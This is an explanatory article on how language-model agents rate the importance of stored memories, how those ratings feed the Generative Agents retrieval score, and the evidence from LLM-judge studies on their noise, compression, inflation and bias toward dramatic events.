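# Errors in the importance ratings language models give to agent memories, and their effect on retrieval

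## How does an agent decide which memories to retrieve?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly uses a large language model to choose its next action, such as running a command, replying to a customer, or moving a character through a simulated town. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything it should take into account must be in the prompt, the text the program sends with each call. To let an agent draw on its past, developers give it a memory store, a saved list of text records of what the agent saw, did, said or concluded. Before each decision, the program copies some of these records into the prompt.

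Many agents choose memories by a retrieval score, which is a weighted sum of recency, relevance and importance. Recency falls with the time since the agent last retrieved the memory or, in some systems, since it created the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is to the current situation. Importance is a rating, usually from 1 to 10, that a language model gives the memory, normally once, when the agent stores it. The agent calculates recency from timestamps and relevance by vector arithmetic, but importance is the model's judgement, made before anyone knows which later task the memory will be useful for.

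*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scheme to run twenty-five characters in Smallville, a simulated small town in the style of the game The Sims. Most later versions use parts of it.

### Why select at all?

Park and colleagues did not send the model the whole memory store because it did not fit into the context window, the longest text a model can take in at once, and because they thought it could distract the model even if it did fit. Summarising everything instead could make answers bland. With a summary of all her experiences in the prompt, the character Isabella Rodriguez, who works at a café, said that her current passions were collaborations for events, cleanliness and organisation. With a selection of memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and about planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

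Context windows have since grown to a million tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), which reduces the need for a separate memory but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives four reasons why agents still need one. Models lose track of material in the middle of a long input. Re-reading an entire history at every turn is slow and expensive. Systems that recall facts almost perfectly in a conversational test can drop to 40–60% when they have to use the same facts in a task such as web navigation. Facts also go out of date, as when a user moves from Berlin to Lisbon, so something has to manage them.

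Agents can also still exceed the hard token limit. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, includes a replay on a server with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On one task, the agent that kept everything reached 37,883 tokens and exceeded the limit in 6 of its 25 steps. The agents with capped memory never went above 16,643 tokens.

### From storage to prompt

In Smallville, every record holds a description in plain language, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. Most records are observations, many of them dull, such as that Isabella is setting out the pastries or that the refrigerator is empty. The same list holds plans for the day and reflections, which are general conclusions the agent draws from its memories, such as that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. The prompt has room for only some of these records.

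When the program stores a new memory, it prompts the language model to rate it. The wording of that prompt affects nearly everything that can go wrong later. Park and colleagues request "the likely poignancy" of the memory on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is "purely mundane" (brushing teeth, making a bed) and 10 is "extremely poignant" (a break-up, a college acceptance). They give no examples for the numbers from 2 to 9. The prompt ends with the memory itself, which in their printed example is a trip to buy groceries, and a blank for the rating. They report that the model returned 2 for cleaning up a room and 8 for asking one's crush out on a date.

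Park and colleagues use the score to separate mundane memories from core ones, and elsewhere they call it importance, but their prompt asks the model to rate poignancy, which is about emotional force. An empty refrigerator is not poignant, but an agent on its way to the shop needs to know about it. The prompt printed in the paper also contains only the scale and the memory. It leaves out the character's goals and other memories for comparison, and it can't include a future question because none exists yet. The paper describes no later revision, so each memory keeps its first score.

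When the agent has to act, the program compares the agent's memories with a text called the query. Sometimes the query is a user's question, but often the program writes it. For example, when the character John Lin sees his son Eddy taking a walk, the program searches John's memories for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. The model then uses a summary of the results to decide whether John should react.

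To get relevance, the program turns the query $q$ and each memory $m$ into embedding vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{relevance}(m,q)=\frac{v_m\cdot v_q}{\lVert v_m\rVert\,\lVert v_q\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For a query about a chemistry test, memories of the teacher should score high and memories of breakfast should score low.

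Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It decays slowly for a simulation that lasted two days. Without retrieval, a memory's recency falls to 0.89 after one day and to 0.5 after 138 hours, or almost six days.

These raw scores sit on very different scales. Importance can run from 1 to 10, while two days of decay only take recency from 1 down to 0.79. Park and colleagues therefore apply min-max normalisation, which rescales each set of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

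$$\tilde{x}_i=\frac{x_i-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

The retrieval score is the weighted sum of the rescaled values:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_{\text{recency}}\cdot\text{recency}+\alpha_{\text{importance}}\cdot\text{importance}+\alpha_{\text{relevance}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

In the paper, all three weights $\alpha$ are 1, so the highest possible score is 3. Normalisation also affects how much harm a wrong rating can do, because the highest and lowest ratings set the scale for all the others.

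An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that Isabella is deciding what to buy and that her store holds three memories.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Rating | Cosine | Recency, rescaled | Importance, rescaled | Relevance, rescaled | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 1.49 |
| Isabella and Maria discuss the Valentine's Day party | 20 | 8 | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
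| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 0 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The refrigerator comes first because it matches the query best. Its rating contributes nothing.

Finally, the program includes the top-ranked memories that fit into the context window. Other programs keep a fixed number. In Stanford University's *Assignment 1*, from a 2024 course on such agents, students keep the top ten memories for each question. A memory that isn't included can't influence the agent's decision, even if it ranked just below the cutoff. The amount of text a system retrieves can also affect results more than the quality of its ranking. Sheverev and colleagues found that Graphiti, a memory system built on a graph of facts, came first on one of their benchmarks while returning up to 2.6 million characters per query, but came last when they limited each system to about 30,000. Ranking errors, including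 errors in importance, should matter most when the agent can retrieve only a little text.

Retrieving a memory resets the time since its last use, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again. This is one possible cause of perseveration, the repeated retrieval of the same memories when others would be more useful.

The ratings also determine when the agent reflects. It reflects when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in Smallville. The agent stores these reflections and can retrieve them later.

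Retrieval does not delete memories. Choosing which memories to keep under a storage limit is a separate decision, called retention. The Smallville store kept a full record.

### The weights in the released code

It is unclear which weights Park and colleagues used in their released code. According to Sheverev and colleagues, all three weights are 1, as in the paper. *Measure Before You Manage* applies the Generative Agents score with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, and a decay factor of 0.99 per step. Its researchers call their version an adaptation, not a replication, so these numbers may not match the original code, and the two papers do not necessarily contradict each other. The code could also set its adjustable weights to 1 and still multiply the terms by fixed constants elsewhere.

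With equal weights, the highest importance rating in the store can make up for the worst match to the query. With weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, it cannot, because importance adds at most 2 points and relevance up to 3. Recency then has little effect, since it accounts for only 9% of the maximum score. Two research groups that both report results for "the Generative Agents score" may therefore have tested rather different rankings.

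Other developers have changed the weights even more. *GenerativeAgentMemory*, a port of the design to the popular software library LangChain, gives importance a default weight of 0.15. *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for the Stanford course (Park, 2024), shows the three-term formula without specifying the weights.

The recency rule is less uncertain. The paper measures recency from a memory's last retrieval, and Stanford University has its students do the same. So does LangChain's *Time-Weighted Retriever*, whose documentation notes that frequently accessed items stay "fresh". These are later adaptations of the original program, but they agree with the published description.

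### What the original evaluation tested

Did the importance ratings make the characters of Smallville behave better? The published evaluation cannot answer that.

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of a two-day simulation, asking about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. They put the same questions to three ablations, versions of the system with parts switched off. The first could not access reflections, the second could not access reflections or plans, and the third could not access anything in the memory store, including observations. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the agent's life supplied a fifth set of answers. A hundred evaluators ranked the five answers to each question by how believable they were.

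The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which generalise the Elo chess rating system to more than two players. The full system scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, the version without reflections or plans 25.64, the crowdworkers 22.95 and the agent without memory 21.21.

Access to memories helped: the full system beat the memoryless agent by about eight standard deviations. But the ablations removed kinds of memory. No condition dropped the importance term, held it constant or replaced the model's ratings with random numbers, so this gap is no evidence that the ratings helped. The paper's remark that directly asking the model for an integer "is effective" comes with no comparison to any other way of scoring importance. An agent that ranked its memories by recency and relevance alone might have done as well, or worse.

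The failures in the paper are only suggestive. Rajiv Patel said he had not been following the local election closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but did not retrieve the memory of hearing about the party, so he was unsure whether there was one. Park and colleagues attribute both errors to failed retrieval, but do not trace either to recency, relevance or importance. They leave tuning the three functions to future work.

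### Where the rating is in use today

Three years later, the scheme is still in use, but the model it ran on, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, is not. Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme. Recent systems are consistent with this, though they differ in what they ask the model to rate.

In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries to infer what a user wants to know beyond the literal question, and tested it in a simulated town with five characters. The agent scores memories by adding recency, importance and similarity, with the largest weight on importance (0.4, against 0.3 for each of the others). A language model rates the importance of each event from 1 to 10. If no model is available, the program relies on keywords that signal emotion. Unlike in Smallville, the ratings don't affect when the agent reflects, which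 it does after every ten observations.

In the coding agents of *Measure Before You Manage*, a separate model call rates each candidate memory from 1 to 10 for future relevance instead of poignancy. Over eight tasks, these ratings took 285 calls on top of the agents' 198 main calls. The study compared whole memory policies, so it did not isolate the importance term either.

*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from Mesa-LLM, a library for simulations with language-model agents, departs further from the original. The model grades each event from 1 to 5, with up to five recent memories as context. Each grade, from "Irrelevant" to "Critical", is described in terms of what the event contributes to the task. The code has no relevance term yet, so the current query doesn't affect the ranking. It adds importance and recency with equal weight and puts the top 30 memories into the prompt.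 The store holds at most 200 entries and, when full, drops the oldest regardless of its rating.

Some designs calculate recency or importance differently. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) describes a conversational agent that also scores memories on recency, relevance and importance, but uses two decay rates for recency, a slow one from creation and a faster one from last access. *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of social media, calculates importance from keywords instead of having a model rate it. Every memory starts at an importance of 0.5 and gains 0.1 for each match with a list of keywords such as "love", "angry", "achieved", "friend" and "objective", up to 1.0. The program multiplies this by a decay factor that falls by 0.1 a day and ignores memories whose product is below 0.3. A new memory without keywords therefore lasts four days if nothing accesses it, and one with five keywords lasts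 seven. The rule is crude, but it always gives the same text the same importance, which a language model may not do.

All of these systems score agent memories, so their descriptions apply directly here. They document how each system uses ratings to rank memories, but not whether the ratings are accurate.

### Four ways a rating can be wrong

An importance rating is miscalibrated when it does not match how much the memory will matter to later tasks. Researchers can look for such errors by comparing ratings with the gold evidence in agent memory benchmarks, which is the set of stored passages that the benchmark's makers mark as necessary for answering a question. This measure is imperfect, since a memory that no test question needs may still matter elsewhere, but it is better than an opinion about what sounds important.

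Ratings can miss in several ways, and it pays to keep them apart because they have different causes and show up in different data.

The simplest kind of error is random noise. The same model can give the same memory a 4 on one occasion and a 7 on another, or a different rating when the memory is reworded. The average of many ratings may be sensible, but an agent that rates each memory only once stores whatever error that rating contains.

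Inflation means that ratings are generally too high. If every memory gets three points too many, the ranking stays the same, because min-max normalisation removes a constant shift. But the agent will reach its reflection threshold sooner. If the threshold is a total of 150, an agent needs about 50 events to reach it when the average rating is 3 and about 25 when the average is 6, so it will reflect twice as often on the same day.

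Compression means that the ratings cluster around a few values and separate memories poorly. It often occurs with inflation, as when a model rates almost everything 7 or 8, but a store full of 2s and 3s has compression without inflation. If all ratings are equal, the normalisation formula would divide by zero. Mesa-LLM then assigns every memory the midpoint of the scale, so the importance term no longer affects the ranking.

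The remaining fault is rating the wrong property. A model can be consistent, use the whole scale and get the average right, and still rate a property that later tasks do not depend on. For example, a message that the code for the office door has changed is correctly rated 1 on the poignancy scale, but the next morning the agent needs it more than any other memory in the store. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce noise but not this error, since the model rates the same property each time. With the prompts in Mesa-LLM and *Measure Before You Manage*, the model instead rates value for the task or future relevance. These properties are closer to what retrieval needs, but they are harder to rate because the model has to forecast what the agent will be doing.

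## How consistent are a model's importance ratings?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, having a model rate the same agent memories several times and counting how often the ratings match. Histograms of raw ratings from running agents and comparisons of how two models rate the same memory store also seem to be missing. *Towards the "Digital Me"* reports the closest thing, a small check in which GPT-4o rated 22 example memories from 0 to 10, with details of the person's life in the prompt. Its ratings fell within the standard deviation of those given by 73 people. This shows that GPT-4o's ratings resemble people's, but not whether it would give the same memory the same rating again. If people's ratings of a memory vary by two points either way, GPT-4o's could vary as much between runs and still fall within that range.

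The rest of the evidence comes from research on LLM judges, which are language models that score texts such as chatbot answers, summaries or exam essays. As in memory rating, the model reads a text and returns a number. But a judge scores the text against a task and a standard, while a model that rates memories has to predict what the agent will need later.

### What the model has to go on

LangChain's version of the Smallville agents keeps the original prompt's poignancy wording, and a comment in the code describes the prompt's purpose as scoring the "absolute importance" of a memory. But the prompt includes only one memory, so the rating can't reflect whether a chat with a neighbour was the most important event of the week or the fifth chat that day. Li and colleagues describe their prompt in one line, "Rate the importance of this event 1–10", which doesn't specify what deserves a 1 or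 a 10.

Because so little determines the rating, several ratings are defensible, which plausibly leads to noise, compression and inflation. If the model assigns 3, 4 and 5 about equal probability, repeated runs will differ. If it defaults to the same number in unclear cases, the ratings will cluster there. It may also overrate an ordinary memory if it has no less important ones to compare it with. These explanations are guesses that researchers have yet to test on memories.

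A longer prompt can still leave out information the model needs to rate importance. The rating prompt in *SF-AMS* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, lists five weighted criteria: stability (30%), relevance to the user's core identity (25%), usage frequency (20%), timeliness (15%) and emotional intensity (10%). Usage frequency includes whether the information "appears in multiple conversations", but the prompt contains only one user message and one reply, so the model lacks information it needs for a fifth of the score.

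Other developers give the model more context. *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents* (2026) gives it a description of the user along with the new record, and has it judge, among other things, whether the matter is likely to come up again. Mesa-LLM adds up to five recent memories, so the model can compare the new event with them. This may remove one kind of inconsistency but introduce another, because the same event can get a different rating depending on what happened just before it.

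### Repeated runs of the same prompt

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) divides the unreliability of LLM judges into four parts: random variation within one judge, systematic bias such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, sensitivity to wording and temperature, and disagreement between judge models. The preference for the first answer can't arise when the prompt holds a single memory, but a similar bias could appear if the model rates a whole list at once. The other sources of unreliability can all affect memory ratings.

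Researchers have known about the random variation since at least 2023. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) recounts that Chiang and Lee noticed that year that LLM judges varied in their ratings of stories, and that Liu and colleagues used the variation by sampling GPT-4's score twenty times and combining the results. To measure the variation, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B) three times on the same texts with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8.

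On two of the tasks, no model reached that level. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversations.

Both tasks call for a label, but another task in the study is closer to memory rating. The models scored summaries from 1 to 5, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. DeepSeek and Qwen reproduced their own scores well for coherence and consistency but very poorly for fluency. Since only the property being scored changed, a model's repeatability on one property is weak evidence about its repeatability on another, and repeatability for poignancy and future need remains unmeasured.

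The correction for chance matters a lot for memories because most of what an agent stores is dull. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that if one label applies 95% of the time, two raters will agree on about 90% of items by chance. A model might likewise rate 95 memories in 100 as a 2. A developer who counted only exact matches between two runs would then think the ratings were stable, even if the few high ratings went to different memories each time.

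Small disagreements between repeated ratings can also change a ranking. In a test reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a program produced eight successive transcriptions of each of 39 tables, and a judge scored all 312 transcriptions three times. The three scores were identical for 68.6% of transcriptions, and the gap between the highest and lowest averaged only 2.58 points, though the largest was 25. Yet the set of top-scoring transcriptions was the same in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables. The eight transcriptions of a table are presumably very similar, so a small change in score is enough to reorder them. Memories in a store vary more, so the most and least important should keep their ranks better, but the many in the middle may be just as hard to tell apart.

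The evidence isn't all bad. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro used an evaluation template to score 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spaceflight problem, five times each. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, was 0.748 for a single score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87. For the average of five scores it was 0.937. That gain is about what the standard formula for averaging $k$ scores with independent errors predicts:

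$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{5\times 0.748}{1+4\times 0.748}\approx 0.937$$

An agent that rates each memory once gets the single-score figure at best, and probably less, because it has no detailed template and no finished solution to check. *MEMOIR* (2026), which describes a memory system that updates importance with use, notes that the importance term in *Generative Agents* is static, so any error in it persists. If a model's ratings average 5 for one memory and 6 for another, and single ratings of each vary around their average with a standard deviation of one point, the agent will store the two in the wrong order about one time in four.

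Averages are much steadier than single scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell high-scoring models from low-scoring ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. These intervals don't show that the score of any single item is steady. Noise is therefore a much bigger problem for retrieval, which depends on the ratings of individual memories, than for the timing of reflection, which in Smallville depends on a running total reaching 150. With an average rating of 3 and the same one-point noise, the total after 50 events would vary by about 7 points, so the agent would reflect only two or three events early or late.

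### Why temperature 0 only hides the noise

Before a model prints a rating, it calculates a score $z_i$ for each possible next token. The temperature $T$ controls how these scores turn into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own distribution, so a rating with a probability of 30% appears in about 30% of runs. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. A test that repeats the same prompt should then get the same rating every time.

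Setting the temperature to 0 does not reduce the model's uncertainty about a rating. Suppose the model gives a memory a 36% chance of a 4 and a 34% chance of a 7, with the rest spread over other numbers. At temperature 0 it always returns 4. If a slight rewording of the memory swaps those two probabilities, the rating jumps to 7, although the average of many sampled ratings would rise by only 0.06. This happens often because agents seldom store the same kind of event in exactly the same words.

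Temperature 0 also discards information. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to the same number. For example, one memory might have a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of an 8, and another a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1. Both get a 4, but their expected ratings are 5.8 and 2.65. The spread of a model's scores may also be informative. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), many of the correlations between this spread and the spread of human judgements lie between about 0.2 and 0.4, so models are somewhat less certain where people disagree more.

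Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested the models without sampling. On the summary-consistency task, average accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen. They conclude that greater consistency lowers accuracy, but these drops are no larger than the ordinary standard deviation between runs, so the real loss may be close to zero. A majority vote over three sampled runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Perfect repeatability doesn't show that a rating is good. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which has two small local models score each answer three times from 0 to 100, reports how often the scores repeat separately from how well they match human scores.

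### Ratings that crowd on a few values

The most extreme compression appears in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in a cross-grading exercise were either 3.5 or 7.5, and a larger set of 150 scores added only a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Another judge used values from 4 to 10 on the contested essays. Haiku's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the researchers describe a collapse of the scale, not of the reasoning. Haiku seems to have decided whether each essay passed or failed and then chosen a number to match. A model rating memories could similarly sort them into "mundane" and "memorable", particularly since the poignancy prompt describes only the two ends of its scale.

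*Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) reports milder crowding. In one experiment, people's ratings lay mostly between 45 and 90 out of 100, while the model's lay mostly between 70 and 85, so a finer scale evidently doesn't guarantee finer distinctions.

Models also tend to give particular numbers instead of adapting fully to the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 2,284 answers on several scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum 78.9% of the time. That figure alone doesn't prove compression, since GPT-5-mini had written the answers itself and many of them were correct. The scores on more unusual scales are stronger evidence. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0, at 58.5%, although a top answer should have received 7.2, and on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the most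 common score was 4.6.

Min-max normalisation can strengthen the importance term when ratings are compressed. If a store holds only 3.5s and 7.5s, every memory has a rescaled importance of 0 or 1, so a borderline memory gains or loses a full point depending on which rating it gets. Compression also magnifies noise. A one-point error changes the rescaled importance by 0.11 when ratings span 1 to 10, but by 1, the largest change possible, when the whole store lies between 7 and 8. This holds for any system that uses min-max normalisation, whatever produced the ratings.

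### Changes of scale and wording

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model's score for a text stays at the same relative position when the rating scale changes. They kept the texts, criteria and model the same across thirteen scales and converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores differed by more than 10 points from its score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of this may be ordinary noise, because the comparison doesn't include repeated runs on the same scale.

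Many of these scales, such as 0.74 to 1.48, are ones no memory developer is likely to choose. Scores were more consistent on familiar scales, but some still shifted. On a scale from 0 to 10, 4.8% of scores for mathematics answers moved by more than 10 points, compared with 20.0% for answers to prompts with explicit instructions. Rounding to whole numbers can't explain these shifts, since even on the coarser 0–5 scale the nearest whole number is never more than 10 points away. On a scale from 0 to 1, which *SF-AMS* uses for memories, the figures rose to 9.0% and 28.1%.

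Scores on tasks that need more judgement were more sensitive to the choice of scale. Averaged over the twelve alternative scales, 19.9% of these scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. An agent can't check a memory's importance when it stores the memory, so importance ratings probably belong with the more sensitive group. They might be even more sensitive, but that is extrapolation.

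The choice of model mattered even more. Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judges on science and mathematics questions, using the 0–5 scale and the odd 0.74–1.48 scale. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 38.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were generally steadier, although the smallest model in the Qwen3 family was the steadiest of that family. Rating every memory an agent stores takes many calls, which tempts developers to use a cheap model. Published figures for a strong judge may then be of little use for predicting how consistent the stored ratings are.

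The language of the prompt also had an effect. When GPT-5-mini graded the same English answers with Korean instructions, the share of large shifts between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales rose from 20.0% to 27.9% on the instruction-following benchmark. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that neither worked examples in the prompt nor step-by-step reasoning improved repeatability or agreement with people on their summary task.

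Kim and colleagues got much steadier scores from GPT-5-mini by telling it what deserves the maximum. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this instruction cut the rate of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2% for mathematics, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for open-ended chatbot answers. The Smallville poignancy prompt already has round limits and an example of a 10, so it should avoid the worst confusion about where the scale ends. However, Park and colleagues give no examples to guide scores in the middle of the scale.

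### Inflation in stored scores

The best evidence of inflation inside a memory store concerns success, not importance. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that save their past attempts at tasks together with a grade, which the agent itself or a similar model assigns without knowing the right answer. They define the bias of a memory as

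$$b_i=r_i-U_i$$

where $r_i$ is the stored grade and $U_i$ is the true usefulness, which only the researchers know. For wrong answers, the average bias was positive: the agents saved their mistakes with grades that were too high.

This kind of inflation is worse than a uniform shift because it adds points only to the wrong memories, which moves them up the ranking. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that no general rescaling can repair it, because the scores alone don't show which ones are too high. The same logic applies to importance ratings under min-max normalisation. The cause may be different, though. A model that grades its own answer has the same blind spots it had when it produced the answer, whereas a model that rates an observation is usually not judging its own work. Reflections are an exception, because the model both writes and rates them.

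Their results also suggest that agreement between models is only limited evidence that a rating is correct. More capable models graded the old attempts more accurately, but their errors still correlated with the original errors. If two models both gave a memory an 8, they might just be overrating the same things.

When models differ in how highly they generally rate memories, replacing an agent's model can leave part of its memory store with inflated ratings. If the old model gave everyday events a 6 and the new one gives them a 3, normalisation will preserve the difference, and everyday events from last year will outrank similar events from today until the old ratings are changed.

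## Do the ratings favour dramatic memories over useful ones?

Even perfectly consistent ratings mislead an agent if they measure how moving an event is rather than how useful the memory will be.

Developers' public prompts show that they ask for ratings of this kind. It is much less clear whether models would favour drama without being told to. Almost all the research on that question looks at summarising and retelling rather than rating memories, and the newer results partly contradict the older ones.

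### Two standards for a rating

With the poignancy prompt from Smallville, a model rates a memory by how much the event would move a person. The other standard is how likely the agent is to need the memory later, which psychologists worked out long before language models existed.

Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, argued that any system with a huge stock of records must sometimes fail to retrieve one, because keeping every record at hand is too expensive. The best it can do is to make the records it is most likely to need the easiest to reach. They call the chance that a person needs a particular memory at a given moment its need probability. On their account, memory considers items in order of need probability and stops when

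$$C > pG$$

where $p$ is the need probability of the next item, $C$ is the cost of considering it and $G$ is the gain from a successful retrieval.

To test whether human memory follows this pattern, they measured how often items came up again in three sources: words in the *New York Times*, speech addressed to children, and the senders of the emails Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. In all three, the chance that an item would come up again depended on how often and how recently it had come up before. The analysis did not consider emotion, and the relationships it found had the same form as those in laboratory studies of human memory.

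Anderson and Schooler also expected most memories to have a need probability close to zero and a few to have a much higher one. If the same is true of an agent's memories, good importance ratings should be mostly low, with a few high ones. Poignancy ratings could have the same distribution, but with different memories rated high.

Their method needs a history of use, which a new memory doesn't have, so the rating at storage has to predict from content alone whether the memory will be needed. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, which applies the same theory to apes, describes the problem for artificial memories as a "bet" about what information the system will need.

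Anderson and Schooler's rule uses the same gain $G$ for every memory, but letting $G$ vary shows why some rarely needed facts deserve a high rating. The numbers below are invented and describe an assistant that helps one person with work and errands.

| Memory | Plausible poignancy rating | Chance of need per conversation | Gain if retrieved | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's sister has broken off her engagement | 9 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
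| The user wants dates written with the day first | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The office door code has changed | 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 |
| The user is allergic to peanuts | 3 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 |

The assistant needs to recall the allergy no more often than the broken engagement, but forgetting it while ordering lunch could be dangerous. Forgetting the instruction about dates does little harm each time, but the instruction applies in every other conversation. Rating the memories by poignancy puts the engagement far ahead of the others.

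*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives a more exact version of this standard for language-model agents. Let $\Delta_q(h,a)$ be how much worse action $a$ is than the best available action when the agent has history $h$ and faces query $q$. A set of histories $S$ can share a single memory state, with a loss of at most $\epsilon$, exactly when one action is good enough for all of them:

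$$\exists a \ \text{ such that } \ \Delta_q(h,a)\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every } h\in S$$

A memory's value depends on the decisions the agent will face, and the amount of emotion in the text is at best a clue to that value. Suppose an agent has stored the current door code and the fact that a colleague cried at lunch. If the user asks "how do I get into the office?", the answer depends on the code but not on the lunch, so the agent can forget the lunch for this query. But the lunch could change the answer if the user asks "should I ask her to take my shift?"

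The paper lists salience among the descriptive criteria it proposes to replace, but it measures similarity, not salience. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the rank correlation between descriptive similarity and whether a memory held compatible evidence was only 0.103. This is a reason for caution about the relevance term, but it doesn't show whether importance ratings do better or worse.

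### GPT-4o and 73 human raters

*Towards the "Digital Me"* contains the only direct comparison of a model's memory ratings with people's. In this small check, GPT-4o's ratings of 22 memories fell within one standard deviation of the ratings from 73 people. The human raters read the same background about the memories' owner as GPT-4o did, and the researchers told them to empathise with that person.

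This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can judge what would matter to a person when it has some information about them, and that it is unlikely to make gross errors, such as rating breakfast above a wedding. That is useful to know for a system meant to speak as a particular person, which is what the researchers were building.

The criterion is wide, though. If people's ratings of a memory are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the people would themselves fall outside one standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2. Then a model that answered 5 every time would pass on every memory with a human average between 3 and 7, and a model that rated everything 1.5 points too high would pass throughout. The data could have supported a much stricter test. With 73 raters and the same standard deviation, the standard error of the human average is

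$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{73}}\approx 0.23$$

so comparing GPT-4o with the average could have revealed errors of about half a point. Twenty-two memories are also few, and a set of examples may not resemble the store of a running agent, where most records are dull.

More importantly, the comparison included no later task to show which of the 22 memories the system would need. The raters judged how significant each memory was to a person, so if people underrate door codes, a model that matches their ratings will too. Close agreement with people would then be a sign that the model shares their bias.

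In the same paper's demonstration, the researchers gave the system five days of chat between a fictional man called Martin and his friend Peter, then had Peter ask about recent projects, plans and sport. Good answers depended on recalling a stalled AI project, a switch from football to the gym, a western series and a concert in March. These things matter to Martin, but they all rank far below a break-up on the poignancy scale. The researchers present this as an illustration, not an experiment, so it is weak evidence of how well the ratings worked.

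### Anchors in the prompt

The most obvious source of a bias towards drama is the instruction. The Smallville scale runs from brushing teeth to a break-up, and a useful but undramatic fact, such as an allergy, has no place on it. A more capable model may not reduce the bias, because it should follow the instruction more reliably.

Later developers have copied these anchors. LangChain kept the poignancy wording. *Learning What to Remember* (2026), a study of which memories an agent should keep under a storage limit, has a model rate each utterance in a conversation for "long-term recall". That sounds like the need standard, but the scale still starts at "mundane" and now ends at "life-changing". The prompt's two worked examples are a 2 for cleaning up the room and an 8 for asking one's crush out on a date.

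The scores in those two examples came from a version of ChatGPT, which returned them in 2023 when Smallville's designers tried their prompt. Here they show another model what a 2 and an 8 look like, so any preference the old model had for romance over housework is now part of the instructions for its successors.

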